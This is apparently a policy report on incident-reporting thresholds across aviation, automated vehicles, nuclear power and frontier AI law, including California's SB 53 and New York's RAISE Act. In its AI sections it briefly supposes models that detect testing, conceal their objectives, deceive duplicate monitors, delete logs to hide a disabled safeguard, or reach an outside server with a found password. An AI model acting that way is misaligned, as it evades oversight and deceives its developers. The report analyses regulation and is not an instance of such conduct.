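The Washington case is strong evidence that better reporting is not enough to prevent accidents. With a lower threshold, PSA would have had more information and might have warned its pilots about Route 4. But the FAA had years of data and a specific proposal from its own staff, and still kept the route. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

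Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The airport's rate of commands to climb or descend was below average, and the radar data included thousands of encounters that pilots may have handled safely. Before January 2025, an FAA analyst would have had to pick out Route 4 from many other possible problems. But controllers had already identified the route as a problem, and its design could leave only 75 feet between a helicopter and a jet, a danger that could be recognized without any statistics.

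One accident also can't show how well aviation reporting works overall, because accidents draw attention to ignored warnings rather than successful ones. If a report leads an airport to repaint a confusing sign and nobody crashes there, no investigator writes about it at length.

The case also doesn't show whether thresholds hide an escalating risk. Most of the NTSB's figures are averages over several years, so they don't show whether close encounters were becoming more common. Runway 33's share of arrivals when traffic was landing towards the north fell from 8.0% in 2019 to 6.6% in 2024. The danger on Route 4 may have been fairly steady for more than a decade, which would have given the FAA plenty of time to notice it.

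Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved in a near midair collision or a collision-avoidance command. To address the FAA's failure to act on what it already knew, the NTSB also recommended an outside audit of how the FAA's air traffic organisation manages safety and an independent review of that organisation's safety culture.

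## Automated vehicles, where crashes are reported and dangerous driving often is not

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021, under its Standing General Order. California has had a similar rule for test vehicles since 2014, but the order is the longest-running national system of compulsory incident reporting for a form of AI. Aviation rules require reports of some harmless events, such as an airliner landing on a taxiway, but the order requires them only for crashes.

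### What counts as a crash

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

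NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. An automated car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes suddenly and allegedly makes another car swerve into a lamp post.

A company's reporting deadline starts running as soon as it learns of an allegation, even an unverified one from a news report or a customer's complaint. Under the securities rule on cyber incidents, the deadline starts running only when the company concludes that the incident is material. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted a broad, objective definition so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements. It publishes the reports every month, with some redactions.

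### The amendment of June 2025

NHTSA raised several of the thresholds on 16 June 2025. The table compares the current rules with NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023).

| Outcome of the crash | May 2023 to June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user involved | Same, sometimes even if no vehicle struck them | Report within five days, only if a vehicle struck them |
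| Airbag deploys | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, ADS | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, Level 2 | Report within five days | No report unless something else triggers one |
| Any other property damage, ADS | Monthly report, whatever the cost | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved |

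The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes a crash that no longer has to be reported, in which another car hits a robotaxi and does less than $1,000 of damage, nobody goes to hospital and neither car needs a tow. If the robotaxi had hit the other car, its operator would still have to report even a scratch. Despite the $1,000 threshold, operators must therefore still report many of the low-damage crashes that are most likely to reveal a fault in the robotaxi's driving.

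The order has hardly changed since. According to Waymo, NHTSA removed the zip code from the reporting form in June 2025 and restored it in September. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the requirements as they were. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation. If it does not, the duty to report will lapse in April 2028.

### How many reports the amendment removes

The old reports often describe damage simply as "minor", so outsiders can only roughly estimate how many would fall below the new threshold.

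Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' accounts of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, all involving vehicles designed to drive themselves without human help in certain conditions. They judged 577 of the crashes (78%) too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. In 528 of those (72% of the total), the automated vehicle was not the one that struck the other. Those 528 crashes are roughly the most that could now go unreported.

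Some of the 528 would still be reportable for other reasons. Up to 63 involved contact with a pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider or motorcyclist, and excluding them all leaves 63% of the total. Crashes where a vehicle was towed must also still be reported. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed 828 crashes from the same years and found that 17% involved a tow but no airbag and no visible injury. If all of those were among the remaining minor crashes, the share would fall to about 46%. Some of the rest must have cost more than $1,000 to repair, so a reasonable guess is that between a third and a half of the old ADS reports would no longer be required.

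The share is smaller for Level 2 systems. NHTSA told the Associated Press that 8% of reported crashes were Level 2 tow-aways with no other reason to report (*Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules*, 2025). Gautam (2025), in *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla, Raise Safety Concerns*, put the share of Tesla's reports at 12% (240 of 2,030). Both figures may be too low, because the Associated Press found that the tow-away column was mostly blank.

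The amendment also makes trends harder to interpret. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 ADS incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Waymo's driverless mileage roughly tripled, from about 40 million to 120 million miles, so incidents per mile seem to have fallen by more than a third. Robotaxis may have become safer, but dropping reports of minor crashes halfway through 2025 would also have lowered the rate.

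Severity has the opposite problem, because an analyst who didn't know about the amendment might think that crashes were becoming more serious. In Jang's data, 29% of crashes from 2021 to 2024 involved a visible injury, an airbag or a tow, compared with 50% of those from January 2025 to August 2026. Counting only injuries and airbags, the share rose from 12% to 13%. Jang points out that operators tow robotaxis that can't resume driving by themselves, even when the damage is slight.

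### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. A video of the incident reached the news, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. Waymo said that the bus had been partly blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's position.

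On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that cameras on school buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by its robotaxis since the school year began in August. In one case, a robotaxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some passes came after Waymo told the district it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused.

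In December NHTSA asked Waymo for details of the Austin incidents, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had finished installing on 17 November. With the older software, a car could slow down or stop for a bus and then drive past it while the lights were still flashing.

The problem recurred. By January 2026 the district had counted at least 24 passes, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. It found that in one January case the car sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals were active, and the assistant wrongly answered no, a mistake that a software update alone wouldn't prevent.

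The update may still have helped. The district recorded about 1.5 passes a week before its November letter and about one per school week afterwards, but there were only five later cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

None of these passes was reportable under the order, because no car hit anything. Teoh and colleagues mention a Waymo vehicle that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. A company must report such a crash within five days, but the order would not have required a report if the car had narrowly missed the child.

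Manufacturers also have a legal duty to tell NHTSA about safety defects, whether or not there has been a crash. But that duty arises only once the company has concluded, or should have concluded, that a defect exists, and a single illegal pass might look like an odd case to fix in the next update.

A duty to report every illegal pass of a bus could have alerted NHTSA in August, but only if Waymo knew about the passes. A car that doesn't recognise a bus's signals won't record that it ignored them, and in Austin the evidence came from cameras that Waymo didn't own.

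School transport officials estimate that human drivers pass stopped school buses around 40 million times a year, so 24 passes don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people. But the whole fleet runs the same software, so a fault in one car is likely to be in the others. A fix can also reach all of them at once, which makes early reports unusually valuable. The district's police said that 98% of drivers who received one ticket for passing a bus never received another.

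### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

This crash was well above the reporting threshold. Under the 2023 version of the order, Cruise had to report it within a day and send an update on the tenth day. The company could be fined up to $26,315 per violation per day if it did not answer "timely, fully, or truthfully". Cruise filed reports but left out the dragging.

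The dragging was the most informative part of the crash because it revealed a flaw in the software. The car wrongly concluded that it had been hit from the side and was programmed to respond by moving out of traffic, which is dangerous when someone is trapped underneath. Every other Cruise robotaxi with that software could have done the same. The first impact showed mainly that a robotaxi, like a human driver, may be unable to avoid someone thrown in front of it.

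More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next morning, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and staff didn't describe what the officials had missed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

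A lower threshold would have made no difference here. It took the video and a credible threat of punishment to correct the record.

Less serious omissions are common. Jang compared companies' written accounts of crashes with the boxes they had ticked on the same forms. In 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed, the account didn't mention the airbag and made the crash sound too minor for the police. The wording can also mislead a reader about which car hit which. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the written accounts identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in just seven of them, even though it was instructed to consider only the contact between the vehicles.

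The public sees less than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to keep the written account of a crash confidential. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the accounts they read. Some companies had blacked out the whole text, so another robotaxi developer reading the report can learn that a crash happened but not why.

### The case for higher thresholds

NHTSA defends the 2025 changes mainly by arguing that minor reports rarely help it find defects. After reading thousands of reports, it concluded that "fender benders" with slight damage were less likely to lead to action than the crashes it still collects. It intended the new limits to exclude many crashes in which another driver had hit a stationary robotaxi. Jang's results lend this some support, since in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck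 another vehicle.

Carmakers worry that the public will misread raw crash counts. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* argues that the reports can't show how safe a system is without more context. The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so a large fleet can look dangerous because it is large. A company can also look worse because it is better at detecting crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that makers of privately owned Level 2 cars may never hear about a crash unless the owner tells them, while cars that send data automatically can alert their makers almost at once.

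Waymo argues that research should focus on crashes that injure people. In 43% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. By its own figures, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. These figures strongly support using injuries to judge overall safety, but they are a weaker argument against collecting reports of minor incidents, since a fleet with an excellent average record can still have a specific fault around school buses.

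Critics say faults show up first in minor crashes. In *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes after Trump's rule change* (Hawkins, 2025), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says these crashes could be "very important in early identification" of problems with driver assistance. For example, if an update made robotaxis brake hard for plastic bags, the first sign might be a rise in minor rear-end collisions. Most of these would now go unreported because the robotaxi is the car that gets hit. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) adds that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes they should.

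The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, would accept an even higher threshold for full reports. It told NHTSA in April 2026 that matching the standard for police reports would greatly reduce the workload and make comparisons with human drivers easier. But IIHS (2026) suggested a shorter form for minor crashes if NHTSA wanted those reports to help find defects.

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. The reduction equals the work of about six full-time employees, spread over some 110 companies. Part of it comes from no longer requiring duplicate reports or monthly statements that a company has nothing to report, and the agency lost no information by dropping those.

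The agency also rejected suggestions that companies should report near misses, because this would add to their workload. That objection is serious if near misses are defined broadly. If robotaxis braked hard once every 1,000 miles and Waymo had to report each case, its 120 million miles in 2025 would have produced 120,000 reports. At NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report, these would have taken 240,000 hours, more than 12 times the current total for the whole industry. Reporting only illegal passes of stopped school buses would have taken far less time. The 24 cases in Austin would have required 48 hours.

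## Nuclear power, where events are ranked by how close they came to an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ranks events at nuclear power plants by how likely they were to lead to reactor core damage. A backup generator that fails in a storm may hurt nobody and cost little to repair, but it counts as serious if few other safeguards remained. The NRC has made these estimates since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which includes events whose probability of core damage reaches a set threshold, regardless of the harm they caused.

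### Origins in the reviews around Three Mile Island

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full estimate of accident risk at US commercial reactors. It worked out which combinations of failures could damage a core and how likely each was. In 1978, a group reviewing the study recommended that the NRC analyse real events the same way, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). An inquiry into the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 then called for a systematic study of operating experience across the industry.

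The NRC started the programme that summer (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004). Minarick and Kukielka reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 for the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), and found 169 precursors.

### How analysts score an event

Two federal rules require plants to report events. One, 10 CFR 50.72, covers urgent notifications, and the other, 10 CFR 50.73, covers the written reports that the programme uses. According to Sattison, plants must report any departure from the basis of their licence and any failure or degradation of a safety function. These triggers are based on the type of event, so a pump that fails during a test can be reportable even though nobody needed it.

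A national laboratory screens out about 85% of the reports. Analysts assess the rest with a computer model of the plant built around event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. The analysts take the event as given and set the failure probability of the equipment that failed to 1. Everything else keeps its usual probability of failure, including equipment that worked on the day, because treating that equipment as certain to work would give every event that ended safely a score of zero.

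In a hypothetical example, a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The core will be damaged only if two diesel generators fail, a steam-driven cooling pump also fails, and workers don't restore power in time. Multiplying the probabilities of these four failures gives the conditional probability of core damage, given the loss of grid power.

| What happened | Diesel A fails | Diesel B fails | Pump fails | Power restored too late | Chance of core damage |
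|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both diesels started | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| Diesel A failed | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Both diesels failed | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 |

In all three cases the plant shuts down safely and nobody is hurt, so a harm-based trigger would treat them alike, even though the last is 2,500 times as close to an accident as the first.

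The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the cut-offs. An event is a precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000,000, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. The precursor cut-off can be higher for events that begin with a disturbance, such as a shutdown or a power cut, because the NRC also compares their scores with that of a routine type of fault at the same plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in 1,000,000, but it did not count as a precursor because the plant's cut-off was 18 in 1,000,000.

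Equipment can also be broken while nothing else goes wrong. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In the simplest case, this is:

duration × frequency of power cuts × (chance of core damage with the fault − chance without it)

Suppose the plant loses grid power once every 25 years on average, and diesel A is broken for three months before anyone notices. The increase is 0.25 × 0.04 × (0.0002 − 0.000004), or about 2 in 1,000,000, which makes the broken diesel a precursor. If a test had revealed the fault after one month, the increase would have been about 0.7 in 1,000,000, below the cut-off.

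Faults can be much worse when they overlap than when they occur at different times. If diesel B was also out for maintenance during one of those 13 weeks, the total rises to about 9.5 in 1,000,000, and that week accounts for four-fifths of it. A plant manager who saw only one of the faults could reasonably think it did not matter much.

The example also assumes that the diesels fail independently. If one diesel failure in ten had a cause that disabled both, such as contaminated fuel, diesel B would fail about 12% of the time when diesel A had failed. The score in the table's second row would rise sixfold to about 12 in 10,000, enough to make the event a significant precursor.

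### The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when it tipped over because the steel that should have held it in place was gone. According to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten through the vessel's carbon-steel head. Only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 mm thick still held in the coolant, and it was meant to resist corrosion, not to bear the pressure.

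No radioactive material escaped. The fuel's metal cladding and the containment building, the other two main barriers, were unaffected. Later that year the company found that debris could have blocked the supply of recirculated emergency cooling water, and that some emergency pumps could have failed.

In September 2004, the NRC estimated that these faults together had created a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery (NRC 2004). According to an NRC newsletter, this was about 100 times the risk from normal operation. The final analysis, NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005), kept the estimate. Changing one main assumption at a time gave results from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. Every figure in that range is above the cut-off for a significant precursor, so this uncertainty did not affect the event's classification.

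The NRC acted long before it had the score. Within two weeks of the discovery it asked other plants how they were inspecting their reactor heads, and it later ordered inspections designed to find cracks before they leaked. Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years. A task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency also set up a clearinghouse that reviews incoming event reports every day, and its inspections began to look for signs of a weak safety culture at plants. In 2010 a compulsory inspection at Davis-Besse found cracked nozzles again, before they had caused comparable damage.

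The programme had not warned anyone about the corrosion, partly because nobody had traced the signs of it to the hole. Boric acid had clogged filters and built up on air coolers and on the reactor head. In 1993 the industry and the NRC had concluded that somebody would notice such a leak before it did serious damage. When the NRC asked for special inspections in 2001, Davis-Besse asked to postpone its own until early 2002, and the NRC agreed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the process behind this decision "lacked credibility" (GAO, 2004).

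Davis-Besse's operator later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay, and it agreed to pay $28 million. A better threshold would not have corrected a false account, here or in Cruise's report on its robotaxi crash.

The risk models also left out the plant's most serious problem, the corrosion of its reactor vessel head, so any probability calculated before March 2002 did not account for it. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* acknowledges that plants' safety designs did not explicitly allow for a head failing through this kind of corrosion, but says the emergency systems should have coped if the lining had burst.

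### Precursor counts since 1969

The NRC's list of significant precursors has 40 from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and none since Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC gave its highest score, a 4 in 10 chance of core damage, to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started the fire, which disabled much of the emergency cooling.

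Lesser precursors still occur every year. In 2024 plants sent in 165 event reports. Analysts examined 24 of them and classed nine as precursors, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). A tenth precursor came from an inspection of a diesel generator at Waterford, for which the plant had filed no event report. Sattison calls compliance with the reporting rules "virtually absolute", but the rules usually don't require a report when one part of a system fails and its backup still works. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant, and they can find some of the failures that plants don't have to report.

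The programme recorded 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. None was a core-damage accident, and only two would have met a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, too few to show a trend. Those two accounted for about 65% of the total risk from all 74, so the programme's lower cut-off mainly adds information about what is failing and how often.

Hunter found no significant trend in the overall rate over those ten years. But diesel generators were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the programme's record for a three-year period. That rise could be chance, since the trend in diesel failures over the full decade was not statistically significant either. Engineers can still investigate it before a blackout occurs and the generators are needed.

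Long-run comparisons are less reliable because the NRC has changed its methods. Early analysts often ignored a single equipment failure if the backup worked, so the NRC thinks they probably missed some precursors. Their simpler calculations may also have overstated the risk of the events they did score. In 2004 Sattison considered it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the annual reports. The NRC is now more confident that safety has improved, though it advises against relying on these data alone. The fall from 40 significant precursors in a decade to none in more than 20 years is probably too large for changes in method to explain.

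The accident record provides a rough check on the scores. The scores on the list of significant precursors add up to about 1.1, so about one such event should have ended in core damage. US commercial reactors had one core-damage accident in the period, at Three Mile Island, which the list excludes. This match is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because even if the expected number of accidents were three, there would be one or none about a fifth of the time.

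The score also captures only part of a report's early-warning value, because it measures how close one plant came to an accident. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, the event most like the later accident at Three Mile Island, scores 1 in 1,000. None of the 36 significant precursors listed from before that accident scores lower. A regulator working down that ranking in 1978 would have reached the most useful warning near the end.

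### What frontier AI lacks

To score a precursor, analysts need a defined accident, a list of the safeguards against it, a failure rate for each safeguard, and a report when one fails. Frontier AI is short of all four. Core damage is a single physical outcome, whereas *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) covers AI disasters as different as an engineered pandemic, an attack on the electricity grid and the loss of control of an AI system. A safeguard against one may not prevent another, and each developer has its own set of safeguards.

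Failure rates are the hardest part to supply for AI. Nuclear plants test their diesel generators regularly, and the NRC's models include the 1.48% of the time that a generator is out for testing or maintenance. An AI developer can test a safeguard far more often, but the results may not apply to the next model, which may be better at getting past it. They may not even apply to the same model outside the test, since a model, unlike a generator, may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic has warned investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives.

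Without good failure rates for the safeguards, an event's score can vary widely. Suppose an agent gets past one safeguard and three remain, each of which fails independently between one time in ten and one time in 1,000. The chance that all three fail is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. By the NRC's cut-offs, the event could be a significant precursor or fall far below the threshold for a precursor.

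Counting the safeguards that remain may still give a useful rough ranking. With the same range of failure rates, an event that leaves one safeguard has a chance of disaster between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. It is therefore at least as dangerous as any event that leaves three, whatever the exact rates. The count can't reliably rank an event that leaves two safeguards against one that leaves three, because their ranges of possible risk overlap.

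It also fails if the safeguards share a weakness, as the two diesels did with contaminated fuel. If an agent can deceive the model monitoring it, and a second monitor is a copy of the first, a developer should probably count the two monitors as one safeguard. Ortega's proposal would help with the list of safeguards by making developers set out in advance their argument that a model is safe to release, then report anything that weakens it.

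The nuclear programme began with crude models, which used one generic set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types and covered only four kinds of initial fault. Reviewers chose events by rules of thumb, such as including any event with two or more failures. The programme first applied the cut-off of 1 in 1,000,000 to events from 1987. For 1990 to 1992, it scored 84 precursors but still set aside 149 other potentially significant events, mostly because they were impractical to analyse. By 1997, it set aside no such events.

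This history suggests that AI developers and regulators can rank failures before they have precise probabilities. But the first nuclear analysts had events to rank because the law had already required plants to file the 19,400 reports they read.

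## What California, New York and the EU make reportable for frontier AI

California and New York require developers of frontier models to report much less than nuclear plants do, which may have to report a pump that fails in a test even though nobody needed it. Both states list the same four reportable events, and three of them count only once they have caused harm. The EU also defines reportable incidents mainly by harm, although its voluntary code for general-purpose models goes further.

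### California's four critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The legislature warns in the act that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving those models.

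The definition of a critical safety incident relies on another term, "catastrophic risk". It means a material and foreseeable risk that a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
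- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

| Critical safety incident | Must it have caused harm? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Yes |
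| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can try to run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose criminals copy a model's weights in March and use the model in September to attack a hospital, and a patient dies as a result. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only in September, when a report is far less useful to the authorities than it would have been in March. Even then, the developer may never find out that its model was involved.

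Papers about SB 53 disagree on this clause. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, write that property damage would also make a theft of weights reportable. That wording comes from SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblower protections. The definition that governs developers' reports requires death or bodily injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report a theft under this clause if the thieves used the model to steal $100 million and injured nobody.

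The clause on catastrophic risks covers harm that results when such a risk materialises. This most naturally means that the disaster must have happened, with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. An AI cyberattack that injured nobody and did $900 million of damage would then fall outside the clause. But a regulator could argue that any harm from a risk of this kind is enough, since the clause doesn't repeat the figures.

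SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and its clause on loss of control applies only if the model hurts somebody, however far the model gets. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused somebody to break a wrist, the developer would have to report it.

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. A model might meet it by deleting its logs to hide from its developer that it had switched off a safeguard. The agent in the earlier example that found an old password and used it to reach an outside server probably wouldn't meet the clause, because it hid nothing. Deceiving a customer or the police wouldn't count either, unless the model was also deceiving its developer.

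The clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is sensible, because researchers tempt models to deceive them and would otherwise have to consider filing a report each time a model did. The exclusion is fairly narrow, though. If a model deceived its developer during a test of its programming skills, the incident could still be reportable.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer has to decide what is material. In the earlier example about share prices, a test raised the chance of a catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1 in 10,000. Shareholders could reasonably ignore this, but SB 53 is about harm to the public. A developer could call the increase material because it was tenfold, or immaterial because the risk was still small, and the act doesn't specify which measure to use. Repeated cases may also seem less and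 less material, as under securities law.

### Where California's reports go

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from developers and the public.

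The report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can add information later. But the act doesn't require an analysis of the causes, so a report could comply and still omit what an engineer would most need to know.

Members of the public can't obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The act doesn't provide for sending them to other developers. From 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. If there are only one or two incidents a year, it may be hard to say anything useful about them without identifying the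 company.

Two other reporting channels don't require a critical safety incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. A harmless escape could appear in that summary, but the act doesn't require it to list individual failures. Employees who work on these risks can tell the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

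Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own safety practices and giving the government ways to check them. The group expects incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and argues that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious ones. One member of the group now works at the Office of Emergency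 Services and another at Anthropic, so both have a professional interest in the outcome.

The incident definition is the weakest part of SB 53 as a source of evidence for legislators. Companies usually have to report only after someone has been injured, so their reports will provide little evidence in the years when legislators most need it. Most of it will have to come from companies' published safety plans and confidential summaries.

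### How New York narrowed its threshold

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to report "critical harm". It also required them to report four kinds of event, even if nobody was harmed, when the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this list with California's definition.

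| | Version signed in December 2025 | Version in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of mass harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Someone steals the weights | Report if it shows an increased risk of mass harm | Report if it leads to death or injury |
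| The model acts without a user's request | Report if it shows an increased risk of mass harm | Report if loss of control causes death or injury |
| A safety control fails critically | Report if it shows an increased risk of mass harm | No separate category |
| Someone uses the model without authorisation | Report if it shows an increased risk of mass harm | No separate category |
| The model deceives its developer | No separate category | Report if it gets around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

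The loss of the four events matters most for early warnings, although the drop in the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 might suggest that the law became stricter. Sidhu and colleagues describe the earlier version as tying incidents to the critical-harm thresholds, a description that omits these events. Under the earlier version, the March theft of weights would probably have been reportable that month, because criminals' possession of a frontier model is fairly good evidence of increased risk.

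New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. As in California, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul had wanted California's 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, but that legislative leaders won the stricter wording. Because a reasonable belief is enough, a developer cannot delay its report by delaying its conclusion, as a company can under the securities rule on cyber incidents. The belief must still concern one of the same four events, so most of the faster reports will be about a death or an injury.

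Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They are exempt from the state's public-records law, although the office may share them with other government bodies. From 2028, the office must send state leaders an annual report that gives anonymised information about incidents and recommends any changes to the law. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state opened its portal on 10 November, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version signed in December set them at $10 million and $30 million.

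DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendments, notes that New York's regulator can make whatever rules it needs to implement the act. California's regulator lacks this power. New York's could perhaps explain what "materially increased" means, with examples, but it couldn't use a rule to remove the requirement for death or injury from the other clauses.

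### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's definition covers more ordinary failures than the state laws do. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
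- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

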